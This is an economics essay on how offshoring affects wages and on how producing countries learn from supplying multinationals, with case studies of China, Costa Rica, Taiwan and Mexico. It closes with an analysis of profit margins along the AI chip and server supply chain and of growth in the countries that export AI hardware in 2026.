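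This is the productivity effect, so called because it works as if low-skilled workers had become more productive. Two other effects usually pull wages down. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg write the percentage change in the low-skilled wage, ŵ, as

ŵ = −Ω̂ + μ₁p̂ − μ₂ dI/(1 − I)

Ω is the cost of the low-skilled tasks relative to the cost of doing them all at home, so a fall in Ω raises the wage. In the example, Ω started at 0.95. The middle term is the relative-price effect, where p is the price of goods that need a lot of low-skilled labour. If a large country offshores more and produces more of these goods, it drives down their price on world markets, which tends to reduce low-skilled pay.

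The last term is the labour-supply effect, where I is the share of tasks done abroad and dI is the increase in that share. With a fifth of tasks abroad, 100 domestic workers can support as much production as 125 could before any offshoring, and with a quarter abroad, as much as 133 could. The economy has to absorb the freed workers much as it would absorb a growing population. Wages need not fall if it can do so by expanding the industries that employ such workers, but they may have to fall if it makes only one product.

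At first there is no productivity effect, because companies have not yet moved any tasks abroad to save money on. Once a large share of tasks has moved, the savings can outweigh the downward pressure on wages from displaced workers. Wright (2013) points out that researchers therefore can't tell from theory alone whether low-skilled wages will rise or fall, and have to measure the effect.

The result also depends on what kind of technology improves. The internet makes many offshored tasks cheaper. A better document scanner lets a company send its paper forms to clerks abroad, but doesn't reduce the cost of a call centre that is already there. The workers who used to process the forms lose that work, and the company saves little on its earlier offshoring to offset their loss. The result also depends on which industry benefits. If only industries that rely on highly skilled staff can offshore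 their low-skilled tasks, low-skilled wages fall even in the small economy.

Samuelson argues that when American capital and know-how spread abroad, foreign workers put the same pressure on lower-middle-class American pay as mass immigration would have. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg disagree, because they think offshoring is better for domestic workers than immigration. When migrating becomes cheaper, the immigrants get the benefit, because employers pay everyone the same wage. When offshoring becomes cheaper, employers get the benefit first, and it can reach domestic workers only if employers compete for them, as they always do in the model.

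### How much of China's growth reached other countries

Hsieh and Ossa (2016), in *A Global View of Productivity Growth in China*, tried to measure the effects Samuelson described. They estimated how fast productivity grew in each Chinese industry between 1995 and 2007. Holding everything else constant, they put those growth rates into a model of world trade that covers the 14 largest economies and groups the remaining countries together. The model includes the terms of trade and lets countries gain or lose firms and profits in particular industries.

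| Change in real income, 1995–2007 | Long run (firms can open and close) | Short run (number of firms fixed) |
|---|---|---|
| China | +253.7% | +218.4% |
| South Korea | +0.23% | +0.02% |
| Japan | +0.08% | −0.01% |
| United States | 0.00% | +0.03% |
| Germany | −0.02% | −0.02% |
| Canada | −0.23% | +0.05% |
| Average outside China | −0.03% | +0.02% |

China therefore kept almost all of the income from its productivity growth. Other countries gained or lost at most about $2 for every $1,000 of income over the whole twelve years.

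Hsieh and Ossa give two reasons. First, even in 2007, Chinese imports made up only 1.1% of total American spending, because people spend most of their money on things like housing and services that rarely come from abroad. A 10% fall in the price of all Chinese imports would have saved Americans about 0.1% of their spending. Second, productivity grew across Chinese industries, by around 2% a year in textiles and leather, a traditional Chinese export, and around 4% in electrical and optical equipment. Samuelson's good and bad cases therefore both happened, and their effects nearly cancelled out.

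These figures are less certain than they look, and Hsieh and Ossa themselves present their results as orders of magnitude. In a draft of February 2011, they had estimated an average gain outside China of 0.48% between 1992 and 2007. Their September 2011 draft gave effects of between −1.2% and +3.6% for individual regions. The later model is more detailed, but the changes show how much the results depend on the design of the model.

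The figures also leave out the effect of falling trade barriers, which also helped China's exports grow. They measure only the effect of Chinese factories becoming more productive, not the overall effect of trading with China.

*The Global Welfare Impact of China* (di Giovanni, Levchenko and Zhang, 2014) uses a trade model to estimate how much other countries gain or lose from trading with China. A 2011 draft covering 75 countries estimated that the average country gained 0.1% of its income, with results ranging from a loss of 0.25% to a gain of 0.73%. East Asian countries tended to gain the most, while many countries that made textiles and clothing lost because they competed with China for the same customers. Trade models of this broad type can compare hypothetical scenarios, and the OECD has since applied them to AI.

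Di Giovanni and colleagues also tested Samuelson's warning by simulating two possible futures. In one, Chinese productivity grows at the same rate in every industry. In the other, it grows fastest in the industries where China is weakest, which is the pattern Samuelson feared. In the simulations, the large majority of countries gain significantly more from the second pattern.

Samuelson had expected his conclusions to hold with many countries and many goods. They didn't, probably because most countries' exports have little in common with American ones. A country that sells clothes faces less competition when Chinese workers leave the clothing industry for aircraft or machine tools, and a country that buys machine tools benefits from having another supplier. The leading producer of those tools may still lose, as Samuelson said, but many customers gain.

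### Cheaper computers and lost jobs

Moving production abroad can greatly affect particular people even when it has little effect on national income. Buyers gain through lower prices. Catherine Mann estimated in 2003, in work cited by Bhagwati and colleagues, that international production had made computers and other information technology hardware 10 to 30% cheaper than they would otherwise have been.

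Much of that hardware goes to businesses, which use it to produce other things. Mann calculated that the lower prices added about 0.3 percentage points a year to American economic growth from 1995 to 2002, or roughly 2% in total. This is far more than Hsieh and Ossa's estimate for the United States, but the two are compatible because Hsieh and Ossa counted only the effect of improvements in Chinese productivity, while Mann included savings from production in every country and the productivity gains of companies that bought more computers. Mann's figure depends on a guess about what computers would have cost if companies had kept making them at home, and the wide range of 10 to 30% reflects that.

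Cheap foreign labor can also make a project possible. Bhagwati and colleagues describe Information Management Consultants, a Virginia company that wanted to write software for genetic research. It couldn't afford to do all the work in the United States, so its Indian subsidiary did most of the coding. The business succeeded, and the company eventually employed six engineers in America for each one in India. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it shows why counting the jobs that move abroad overstates the jobs lost at home.

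Competition from imports can also push firms to modernise. Hsieh and Ossa cite research by Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen, who found that European firms adopted new technology faster when they faced Chinese competition, and that employment shifted towards more technologically advanced firms. This shift is good for productivity, but some workers at less advanced firms may have had to look for other jobs.

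The losses fell most heavily on the places that made the same goods as China. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared American local labour markets with more and less exposure to Chinese imports. According to Hsieh and Ossa's summary, the more exposed places had higher unemployment, lower wages and fewer people working or looking for work.

This kind of comparison measures differences between places, so it misses anything that affects them all equally. If a television becomes $50 cheaper in every town, the comparison doesn't capture the saving. The results are therefore good evidence that imports hurt some communities, but they don't show whether the country as a whole lost.

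Hsieh and Ossa's model combines the gains from cheaper imports with the losses from lower wages and export prices, and for the United States the total is close to zero. But the model assumes that each country has a fixed supply of labour and that all of it is always employed, so it leaves out the output lost when, for example, a machinist spends two years looking for a job. The true American result was therefore probably somewhat worse than the model's, at least while displaced workers were looking for new jobs.

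Bhagwati and colleagues report figures from Lori Kletzer, who followed workers displaced from American manufacturing between 1979 and 1999. About 6.45 million of them, or 38%, came from the industries with the largest increases in import competition. Of these, 64% found another job within two years. Among those who did, 36% moved to a better job, but 35% took a pay cut of at least 15%. So about 58% of the workers displaced from these industries either had not found work within two years or had taken a pay cut of at least 15%.

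Bhagwati and colleagues are not convinced that trade was to blame. Workers from industries with less import competition fared about as badly, with 65 to 67% finding work within two years and 34 to 38% of those taking the same large pay cuts. The economists suspect that new technology was reducing demand for less skilled workers everywhere, and point out that an industry's import share can rise for reasons other than foreign competition. These are fair criticisms of the label "trade-displaced". But the similar outcomes show only that workers who lose factory jobs fare badly whatever the cause, not how many would have kept their jobs if imports had grown more slowly.

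Offshoring of services was still small at that time. Bhagwati and colleagues estimated that it eliminated no more than 65,000 American jobs a year, about 0.05% of the labour force. But the losses could still be serious in a town where one call centre was the main employer.

The buyers' gains don't automatically reach the people who lost their jobs. A family that saves $200 on a computer spends it on something else, and most of that money goes to towns other than the ones that lost the jobs. Displaced workers also pay less for computers, but the savings make up for only a small part of a 15% pay cut.

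A government could in principle redistribute some of the gains. In the invented example where workers' pay fell from $20 to $16, it could tax the owners $400 of their $440 gain and give it to the workers, leaving the workers as well off as before and the owners $40 ahead. Economists often cite this possibility as proof that a country benefits from trade. Samuelson asked why anyone else should accept that argument without evidence that the government has paid the compensation or ever will. The United States had offered assistance to manufacturing workers displaced by imports since the 1960s, but in 2004 economists were still discussing whether to extend it to service workers.

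## What producing countries learn from making foreign companies' products

Assembling an iPod or an iPhone earned China only a few dollars per device, but a country may also learn from the work, and governments clearly hope it will. Special economic zones, which offer companies tax breaks or other privileges, grew in number from 76 in 1986 to over 4,500 in 2018 (Alfaro-Ureña, Manelici and Vasquez, 2021, *The Effects of Joining Multinational Supply Chains*). Krugman assumes in his model that poorer countries learn to make new products at a steady rate, but whether they do depends on what happens between particular firms.

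A foreign customer may train its supplier. In *Does Foreign Direct Investment Increase the Productivity of Domestic Firms?*, Javorcik describes a Czech maker of aluminium castings that won its first contract with a multinational (a company that operates in several countries). The customer's staff visited two days a month to improve quality control, and the Czech firm then used the same methods on products for other customers. Some customers only reject parts that fall short, so the supplier has to work out how to improve. Engineers who learned their work at a foreign company can also join a local one or start their own. A foreign company can also transfer designs and production methods directly by selling a licence or forming a joint venture, a new firm it owns with a local partner.

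Economists call these benefits spillovers when the foreign company does not receive their full value in return. Multinationals have little reason to stop their suppliers from learning, since they want better parts, but they do have reason to keep know-how from competitors. Javorcik mentions that they can do this through secrecy, patents and higher wages for trained staff.

### Local suppliers in Costa Rica

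Productive firms are more likely to win multinationals as customers, so the productivity of a multinational's suppliers doesn't show that they learned anything from it. In Costa Rica, firms that later supplied multinationals already employed 19% more workers than similar firms. Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues could separate this selection from learning better than most researchers, because Costa Rican firms must report to the tax authorities every customer and supplier with whom they do more than about $4,200 of business a year.

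In these records, 3,697 domestic firms made their first sale to a large multinational between 2010 and 2015. The firms had 17 workers on average, and their first-year sales to the multinational averaged $62,400, about a fifth of their total sales. Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues measured how much each firm changed from the year before that sale. They compared this with the change at firms in the same industry and province that had not just started supplying a multinational, including many that never did.

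| Change from the year before the first sale | In the year of the sale | Four years later |
|---|---|---|
| Total sales | +16% | +33% |
| Workers | +6% | +26% |
| Sales to all other customers | −19% | +20% |

The suppliers' total factor productivity, or output relative to the inputs used, was 4 to 9% higher after four years. They sold less to their other customers at first, probably because they couldn't expand quickly enough to serve everyone. Sales to those customers later grew, and this is the better evidence of learning because the multinational's own orders can't account for it.

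The suppliers had not been growing unusually fast before their first sale to a multinational. Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues also looked at firms that made a first sale to the government, a large domestic company or a domestic exporter. Their gains were smaller and disappeared by the third year, so winning a big customer was not enough to produce the same gains. A government programme draws up shortlists of suppliers for multinationals, and the shortlisted firms that won contracts did better than those that lost, although this comparison covered only 31 contracts. The main results also held without the firms that had recently hired from a multinational, so new staff don't seem to explain them.

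The tax records contain sales but not prices, so a firm that only raised its prices would also appear more productive. A survey of 106 suppliers and 58 multinationals makes it less likely that higher prices explain the apparent gains. More than two-thirds of the suppliers that had received help from their first multinational customer said the customer expected the same or lower prices in return, in many cases for better products.

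Learning from multinationals was demanding for the suppliers surveyed. Half improved their management or organisation, and 27% had their existing staff work harder. One owner said it was "as if being thrown into the water without knowing how to swim". While 69% of the multinationals said they gave new suppliers explicit support, only 44% of suppliers said they had received any. Suppliers reported paying for most of the changes themselves, and most of those interviewed in person had made at least one deal with a multinational at a loss. Part of the benefit therefore went to the multinationals, which got better parts at the same price.

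### Suppliers gain more reliably than rivals

Without such detailed tax records, researchers must estimate who supplies whom from input-output tables. Suppose sawmills sell half their output to furniture makers, and foreign investors own a fifth of the furniture industry. The sawmills' contact with foreign customers is then measured as 10%. Javorcik calculated this measure for Lithuanian manufacturing from 1996 to 2000 and compared changes in it with changes in individual firms' productivity. An increase of four percentage points was associated with domestic firms in the supplying industry each producing 15% more from the same inputs.

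That is a very large effect, considering that the average industry's contact with foreign customers rose by about four and a half points in those four years. The method also can't identify which sawmills sold to foreign-owned companies. Similar industry measures that Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues calculated for Costa Rica predicted less than 1% of the actual links between firms. The Lithuanian study is therefore reasonable evidence that suppliers gained, but weak evidence of how much they gained.

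Javorcik found no robust gain, however, for Lithuanian firms in the same industry as the foreign investors. Earlier studies of Morocco, Venezuela, the Czech Republic, Bulgaria, Romania and Poland had found either no significant effect on such firms or a negative one. One reason is that a firm that loses customers to a foreign competitor has to spread its fixed costs over fewer sales. In a World Bank survey in neighbouring Latvia, 14% of local firms said they had learned about new technologies from foreign firms in their industry, but 29% said they had lost market share to them.

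Gorodnichenko, Svejnar and Terrell, in *When Does FDI Have Positive Spillovers*, found a similar pattern in 17 formerly planned economies between 2002 and 2005. Local firms became more productive when the industries they sold to had more foreign investment, but there was no consistent effect on firms that competed with the investors. Javorcik cites convincing evidence that firms in the same industry as the investors have benefited in two richer countries, Britain and the United States.

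### Joint ventures in China

For many years, China let foreign companies in many industries set up factories only with a Chinese partner. Volkswagen formed the first such joint venture in the car industry in 1985, and General Motors later gave its venture the designs for several Buick and Cadillac models. In 2003, the phone maker Huawei formed a joint venture with the American company 3Com, and 3Com let the venture use its internet technology.

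Jiang, Keller and colleagues (2018), in *International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers*, examined what the Chinese partners learned. They matched a government list of joint ventures with data on manufacturing firms and patents for 1998 to 2007. Their main estimates measure know-how that passed beyond the joint venture to the Chinese company that part-owns it.

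Foreign investors preferred partners that were large, productive and already filing patents. To account for this, Jiang and colleagues compared each firm before and after it became a partner, and subtracted the change at firms that never became partners. Becoming a partner raised total factor productivity by 7.3%, or by 15% with a statistical method that allows the effect to differ between firms and years. Patent applications rose by about 5%, but this estimate is rough because partner firms filed fewer than one application every two years on average.

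The two groups' productivity had not diverged noticeably in the years before the joint ventures, which supports the comparison. In one test, however, firms whose productivity was already rising were more likely to become partners. Jiang and colleagues found that this result depended on how they measured growth, but some of the apparent learning may still be growth that would have happened without the joint ventures.

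Direct competitors also gained in China, unlike in the studies of Eastern Europe. For each additional percentage point of an industry's sales that came from joint ventures, the TFP of Chinese firms in that industry was about 0.9% higher before 2002 and 1.5% higher afterwards. Suppliers gained only in the later period. Patenting by competitors initially fell as joint ventures grew, perhaps because firms were racing for the same patents. Jiang and colleagues calculate that spillovers within industries explain about 5% of the growth in average productivity between 1998 and 2007, which they consider a sizeable share.

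China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001 and dropped the joint-venture requirement for many activities. Equity and contractual joint ventures together fell from over 60% of foreign investment in 1997 to about 20% in 2012. Even so, spillovers grew as the rules were relaxed. Jiang and colleagues suggest that foreign companies brought better technology once WTO membership made Chinese policy more predictable. China was also becoming more advanced, which may have made it easier for local firms to learn. The data can't fully separate these explanations, but they don't suggest that local firms learn only when foreign companies are required to form joint ventures.

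A joint venture can weaken a partner's reasons to learn. A Chinese carmaker that receives half the profits from the Buicks its joint venture sells has less to gain from developing a competing car. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2018 study of the Chinese car industry by Howell, who wrote in its title that the joint-venture policy "backfired".

### Technology as the price of market access

By the 1970s many developing countries required multinationals to hand over technology in return for access to their markets, according to *Quid Pro Quo* (Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott, 2015). China has made the same demand, but its market is much larger. This matters for companies such as carmakers, which can use one design in every country where they sell. Suppose a new design costs $1 billion and would earn $800 million in the rest of the world and $300 million in China. If sharing the technology halves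 the earnings in China, the total falls to $950 million, less than the design costs, and the company drops the project. A small country's demands would rarely change the decision, because so little of the total comes from its market.

*The Costs of Quid Pro Quo* (Prescott, 2015) reports estimates from a model of the world economy built on this idea. The model estimates that by 2010 more than half of the technology owned by Chinese firms had come from foreign companies. It also estimates that the policy led companies in advanced countries to invest less in innovation, which left their stock of knowledge about 5% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

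Both figures depend heavily on the model. Nobody can observe most of the deals, so Holmes and colleagues inferred how strict China's demands were from how much foreign companies invested there. If investment was low for other reasons, such as bureaucracy, they may have wrongly attributed this to the policy. The "more than half" estimate measures where technology came from, not how much it raised Chinese incomes, so it does not conflict with the much smaller effects that Jiang and colleagues found.

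The policy works like a tax, except that companies hand over know-how instead of money. China had a lot to gain from it and little to lose from retaliation, because it owned little technology that other countries could demand. WTO rules forbid the practice, but Prescott argues that the rules are hard to enforce because the negotiations are secret and companies that want to sell in China have reason not to complain. American officials did complain, and the issue was central to the trade war that began in 2018.

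A company can lose rent by sharing technology it developed, so companies limit the loss by restricting where their partners may use it. General Motors' partner SAIC has a share of the rights to make certain models in China, but can't sell them in the United States. Similarly, when a Chinese firm and a foreign partner jointly own a patent in China, the foreign partner alone owns any matching patent abroad in virtually every case.

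The host country gains only part of what the innovator loses. If new competitors force the innovator to cut its prices, some of the lost rent goes to buyers, wherever they live. Many of the lessons suppliers learned in Costa Rica, such as how to deliver on time, didn't reduce the rent of the multinationals they supplied.

### How Taiwan learned to make chips

Taiwan shows how far such learning can go. American electronics companies began opening factories there in the 1960s because wages were low. Workers assembled televisions and put finished chips into their packages, but the harder work of making the chips happened elsewhere.

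Assembly gave Taiwan experienced technicians and managers, but not the ability to make chips, which the government bought separately. In 1976 the government's Industrial Technology Research Institute licensed a chip-making process from the American company RCA, which also trained a few dozen Taiwanese engineers in its own factories. The process was not the most advanced of its time. The institute used it in a pilot factory to make simple chips for products such as electronic watches. In 1980 it spun off a company, United Microelectronics, to produce chips commercially.

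Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) followed in 1987. The government provided almost half the money, and the Dutch company Philips took a stake of over a quarter and licensed its technology to TSMC. The founder, Morris Chang, also brought know-how from 25 years at Texas Instruments. TSMC made only chips that other companies had designed. Customers could therefore show it their designs without creating a competitor, and TSMC gained experience from all their orders.

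By 2020, only TSMC and Samsung were mass-producing the most advanced processors. A company with enough money can buy much of the same machinery, but it also needs years of practice at keeping the share of faulty chips low. The scarcity of companies that can make these chips gives TSMC bargaining power and is one source of Taiwan's current export boom.

Other Taiwanese companies, such as the iPod's assembler Inventec, also became highly skilled but earned little rent. Learning raises a country's productivity in either case, but it brings in a large share of a product's price only if few others have learned the same thing.

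Taiwan's policy might not work elsewhere. Other governments have spent heavily on chip industries with much less success, and TSMC might have failed if more chip designers had kept their own factories. Besides foreign assembly, Taiwan needed licences, engineers and an investor willing to wait.

### Mexico's assembly plants and the conditions for learning

Mexico began its maquiladora programme in 1965, at about the same time as the first American electronics factories opened in Taiwan. Maquiladoras are factories, mostly near the American border, that import parts without paying duty, assemble them and export the result. By 2000 they employed more than a million people, but for decades Mexican suppliers provided only around 2 or 3% of the materials the factories used.

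The rules and the location both favoured imported parts. American suppliers were often a short drive away, and head offices in the United States frequently did the purchasing. Mexican firms that received no orders could not learn from customers' complaints. There were exceptions, such as the car-parts company Delphi, which opened a large engineering centre in Ciudad Juárez in 1995, but most factories brought Mexico wages without creating much of a local supply industry. Local firms in Viet Nam face a similar problem, because most of Samsung's suppliers there followed it from abroad.

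Local buying is therefore one condition for suppliers to learn. In Lithuania, Javorcik found gains from foreign projects with a local co-owner but no significant effect from fully foreign-owned ones, probably because local owners already know local suppliers. In the Latvian survey, over half of the partly foreign-owned companies bought their inputs locally, compared with 9% of the fully foreign-owned ones.

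How much a supplier gains also depends on what it sells and how much. In Costa Rica, the productivity gains were concentrated among firms whose first sales to a multinational were larger than the median. Suppliers of parts that were important to the customer's production gained more than others. Manufacturers gained about twice as much as service firms, and farms did not gain at all.

To benefit, local firms must be able to use what foreign companies show them. Lithuania had about 2,000 research scientists and engineers per million people in the 1990s, nearly as many as Korea and twelve times as many as Brazil. That may be why its firms benefited when others did not, although Costa Rican suppliers learned a good deal about management without doing much research. In China, the younger, smaller and privately owned partners gained most from joint ventures, even though foreign investors preferred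 large partners.

Finally, local firms can learn only if the foreign company has useful knowledge. Costa Rican suppliers gained most from multinationals based in countries with good management practices, and Chinese partners tended to gain more from American and British investors than from others. Suppliers to the smaller multinational operations in Costa Rica gained more than suppliers to the largest, perhaps because a very large buyer can easily import what it needs and has less reason to help a local firm improve.

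## Who earns the money spent on AI chips and servers

Making an AI server involves many of the same countries as making an iPhone, but some suppliers keep far more of what they are paid. The most expensive part is usually the accelerator, a processor that does the enormous number of simple calculations an AI model needs. The American company Nvidia designs most accelerators on the market but has no chip factories. TSMC makes the processors in Taiwan. SK hynix and Samsung in Korea and Micron in the United States make the memory, including high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of chips right beside the processor. TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging, which joins the processor and the memory on a common base.

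Assemblers such as Taiwan's Foxconn, which also makes iPhones, build the accelerators into servers. Data centres then house, power and cool the servers. Earlier in the supply chain, the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon, and is the only maker of the most advanced ones.

### Margins along the chain

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Of every $100 it received, about $25 covered the cost of its products, and most of that goes to suppliers. Another $8 paid for research, sales and administration, and the remaining $67 was operating profit.

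Nvidia's main suppliers also have very high margins. TSMC's gross margin rose by 6.9 percentage points in a year to 66.4% (黃, 2026, *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*). SK hynix earned an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on sales of 104.6 trillion, a margin of about 80% (SK hynix, 2026). Its gross margin must be higher, because gross margin doesn't subtract research and administrative costs.

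| Company | Period | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (chip design) | Aug–Oct 2026 | $115.8 billion | 74.8% | 67% |
| TSMC (chipmaking and packaging) | Jul–Sep 2026 | $46.7 billion | 66.4% | 58.7% |
| SK hynix (memory) | Jul–Sep 2026 | about $79 billion | above 80% | 80% |
| ASML (chipmaking machines) | 2025 | €32.7 billion | 52.8% | about 35% |
| Foxconn (assembly) | 2024 | NT$6.9 trillion | about 6% | about 3% |

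These margins are for whole companies, so they include products other than AI chips and servers. TSMC also makes iPhone processors, and Foxconn's figures include phones and televisions. The rows for ASML and Foxconn are older and don't cover the latest part of the boom.

Nvidia, TSMC and SK hynix now make much more profit per dollar of sales than Microsoft and Intel did in 2005, and Dedrick and colleagues considered those two unusually profitable. Today's AI chips are hard to replace, unlike the iPod's hard drive. Only a few companies can make the memory, TSMC has little competition in making the most advanced processors, and many programmers have built their work around Nvidia's software.

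Foxconn's position is closer to that of the iPod's assembler. If it sells a rack of servers for $3 million at a gross margin of 6%, it keeps $180,000, and most of the rest pays for parts. The margin is low partly because the sale price includes those expensive parts. If the customer bought the parts and paid Foxconn only for assembly, Foxconn could earn the same $180,000 on much smaller sales. Other Taiwanese companies can do similar work, which limits what any of them can charge.

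ASML's lower margin is harder to explain, since no other company can make its most advanced machines. But it has only a handful of large customers, and the machines are very expensive to build. ASML also sells them long before the chips are made, so when chips become scarce, chipmakers can raise their prices at once, but ASML can't raise the price of machines it has already sold.

### How the price of one accelerator divides

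Nvidia doesn't publish what its individual products cost to make, so analysts estimate it from the likely prices of silicon, memory and packaging, much as teardown firms do for phones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that Nvidia's B200 accelerator cost about $6,400 to make, with a likely range of $5,700 to $7,300. Memory accounted for nearly half of this. The accelerator sold for roughly $30,000 to $40,000.

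The next table is based on an assumed price of $35,000 and assumed payments to suppliers of $3,000 for memory and $3,400 for everything else. These payments are divided into profit and cost using the operating margins of SK hynix (about 47%) and TSMC (about 51%) from the autumn of 2025. TSMC is assumed to have done all the work apart from the memory.

| Part of the price | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
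| Nvidia's gross profit | $28,600 | 82% |
| Memory maker's operating profit | $1,400 | 4% |
| TSMC's operating profit | $1,700 | 5% |
| Suppliers' wages, materials, machines and research | $3,300 | 9% |

Nvidia's share could range from 76% to 86%, depending on where the actual price and cost fall within their estimated ranges. The estimates of the suppliers' shares are rougher, because a company's average margin may differ from its margin on parts for this accelerator. Nvidia's gross margin on all its products was 73.4% at the time, lower than 82% partly because it also sells complete systems that include many parts bought from other companies.

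Even the low estimate is far above Apple's 42% of the price of an iPhone 7. The two figures are not quite comparable, because retailers take part of the price of a phone but not of an accelerator. But other companies' parts and work also made up a larger share of the iPhone's price, at $200 or more in a phone costing several hundred dollars, compared with perhaps $6,400 in a B200 costing $35,000.

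### The memory shortage

This split probably understates the memory maker's share today. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, SK hynix's revenue rose by 328% and its operating profit by 632% (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). These percentages imply that about 90 won of every additional 100 won in revenue became operating profit. Making more chips would also have raised costs, so most of the increase in profit must have come from higher prices and a shift to more profitable products.

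Samsung's results were similar. It estimated its operating profit for the quarter at 107.4 trillion won on sales of 195 trillion, as 권 reports in *TSMC, 3분기 매출 62.7조원 '사상 최대'…시장 전망치 웃돌아* (2026). That includes profit from phones and televisions, but they can hardly explain a ninefold increase in one year. At the exchange rate Nam uses, the two Korean companies together made about $144 billion in operating profit, nearly twice Nvidia's $77.5 billion.

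So Korea earns far more from the AI boom than its small share of a B200's price suggests. Most of the memory makers' income comes from customers other than Nvidia. Nvidia spent about $29 billion in total on production in the quarter, well under half of SK hynix's sales. Data centres also need ordinary server memory and storage drives, and sales of both contributed to SK hynix's record results.

People who buy laptops and phones pay for part of the memory makers' gains from AI, even if they have never used it. The companies that make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for AI chips also make ordinary memory, and a factory that switches to HBM makes less of the ordinary kind, which can raise its price. If the memory in a $600 laptop becomes $60 more expensive and the manufacturer passes on the cost, the buyer loses $60 of consumer surplus, much of which becomes profit for the memory maker. In this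 case, the gain for Korea's exporters is a transfer from laptop buyers rather than new value created by AI spending.

How much of the profit is rent depends on how long the shortage lasts. Memory makers have always had good and bad years, and investors need some very profitable ones to make up for losses like SK hynix's operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023. But SK hynix now earns more than ten times that in a single quarter. The company expects the shortage to last through 2030, and Nam reports that long-term agreements already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. New factories could end the shortage sooner, as they have ended earlier ones.

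Nvidia may already be giving up some of its margin to suppliers. It expects a gross margin of 71 to 72% on revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). At that revenue, production would cost about $4 billion more than at a margin of 74.8%. Expensive memory is a likely reason, though starting production of a new generation of servers can also raise costs. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion. These commitments give suppliers some assurance that they can sell the output of new factories, and leave Nvidia with much of the risk if demand falls.

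### Growth in the countries that export AI hardware

These profits are now large enough to affect national economies. In the first quarter of 2026, economic growth in the main AI hardware exporters (South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand) beat the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) forecasts by 4.4 percentage points on average, while growth in the rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points, according to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026).

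Korea grew at an annualised rate of 7.5%, compared with a forecast of 1.8%. An annualised rate shows how much an economy would grow if it kept up the same pace for a year, so Korea's output rose by about 1.8% in three months. The 4.4 points measure how much the IMF had underestimated growth, not how much AI added to it, and the IMF's forecasts already allowed for some demand from AI. 杨 reports in *AI热潮抵消战争冲击，IMF：今年全球经济增长3.0%，上调中国经济增长预期* that the IMF raised Thailand's 2026 forecast from 1.5% to 1.9%, partly because of technology exports and investment and partly because of emergency government spending.

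By October, the IMF expected Taiwan's economy to grow by 10.7% in 2026, the fastest rate in the Asia-Pacific region (Focus Taiwan's *IMF sharply raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP growth forecast to 10.7%* (2026)). It also raised its forecast for Korea to 3.3%, which The Korea Herald's *IMF raises S. Korea's growth forecast to 3.3% amid chip supercycle* (2026) attributes to strong semiconductor exports.

GDP growth leaves out changes in the terms of trade, such as Korea's gain from selling the same memory chips at a higher price. Expensive oil worsens Korea's terms of trade, because the country imports nearly all its oil. The difference between Taiwan's 10.7% growth and Korea's 3.3% therefore does not mean that Taiwan gained three times as much.

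Export figures also overstate what the exporting country earns, as they did with the iPhone. The recorded price of a server shipped from Taiwan includes the margin of the American company that designed its accelerators. The World Trade Organization estimated in October 2025 that AI-related goods accounted for about 42% of the growth in world goods trade in the first half of that year, though they made up only about 15% of trade. This is good evidence of a boom, but because trade figures count the full price of the goods, it is a poor guide to who received the income.

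Some of the income from Taiwanese and Korean exports goes to other countries that supply machines, chemicals and software. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) calls these effects value-added spillovers and examines them for the two economies' technology exports. A Dutch worker who builds a machine for TSMC benefits from AI spending even if the Netherlands sells no servers. For most countries the effect is likely to be small, because few make anything a chip factory needs.

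The customers are even more concentrated than the suppliers. The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported AI equipment, as the Associated Press reports in Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). If a few American cloud companies cut their orders, Taiwan and Korea would quickly lose much of their extra growth. On the day the IMF published the demand figure, investors across Asia sold AI-related shares and the Korean stock market closed 5.5% lower.

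### Separating AI from the energy shock

According to the IMF's October figures, 32 economies account for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April. A war in the Middle East also contributed to this drop, so it doesn't measure only how narrowly the AI boom has spread its gains. The war closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. The IMF expects oil to cost an average of $95.74 a barrel in 2026, about 41% more than in 2025.

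The number of economies needed to account for 95% of growth in world output can fall even if no country grows faster. For example, if five economies each add $18 billion to world output and five others each add $2 billion, the total is $100 billion and it takes eight economies to reach 95% of it. If an energy shock then stops all growth in the five smaller contributors while the larger five grow as before, the total falls to $90 billion and only five economies are needed.

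Energy caused much of the damage between July and October. The IMF cut its 2026 forecast for Saudi Arabia by 5 percentage points, to a contraction of 3.3%, and expects output in Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar to fall by more than 10%, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). The IMF lowered its forecasts for about 47% of all economies. The closure of the strait would have reduced world growth by 0.9 points on its own, but other oil supplies and stored oil limited the loss to about 0.3 points.

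Taiwan and Korea are also too small to account for much of the concentration. The IMF weights each country by the size of its economy, adjusted for local prices. Taiwan produces about 1% of world output by this measure, so its growth of 10.7% adds about 0.1 percentage points to world growth of 3.1%. Korea adds around 0.05. Together they contribute about a twentieth of world growth. China, with nearly a fifth of world output and forecast growth of 4.5%, contributes more than a quarter. The large economies would have been high on the list of 32 without AI, although it also supports their growth, for example through American investment in data centres.

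Comparing energy importers gives a better idea of AI's separate effect. Korea relies heavily on oil and gas from the Middle East and still grew much faster than forecast. Energy importers with few links to the technology industry, including many poor countries, face larger import bills, weaker currencies and falling real incomes. Since the oil shock also hurt Korea, its growth probably understates how much chip exports helped. The comparison is rough, because Korea is richer and can afford to support its economy in other ways.

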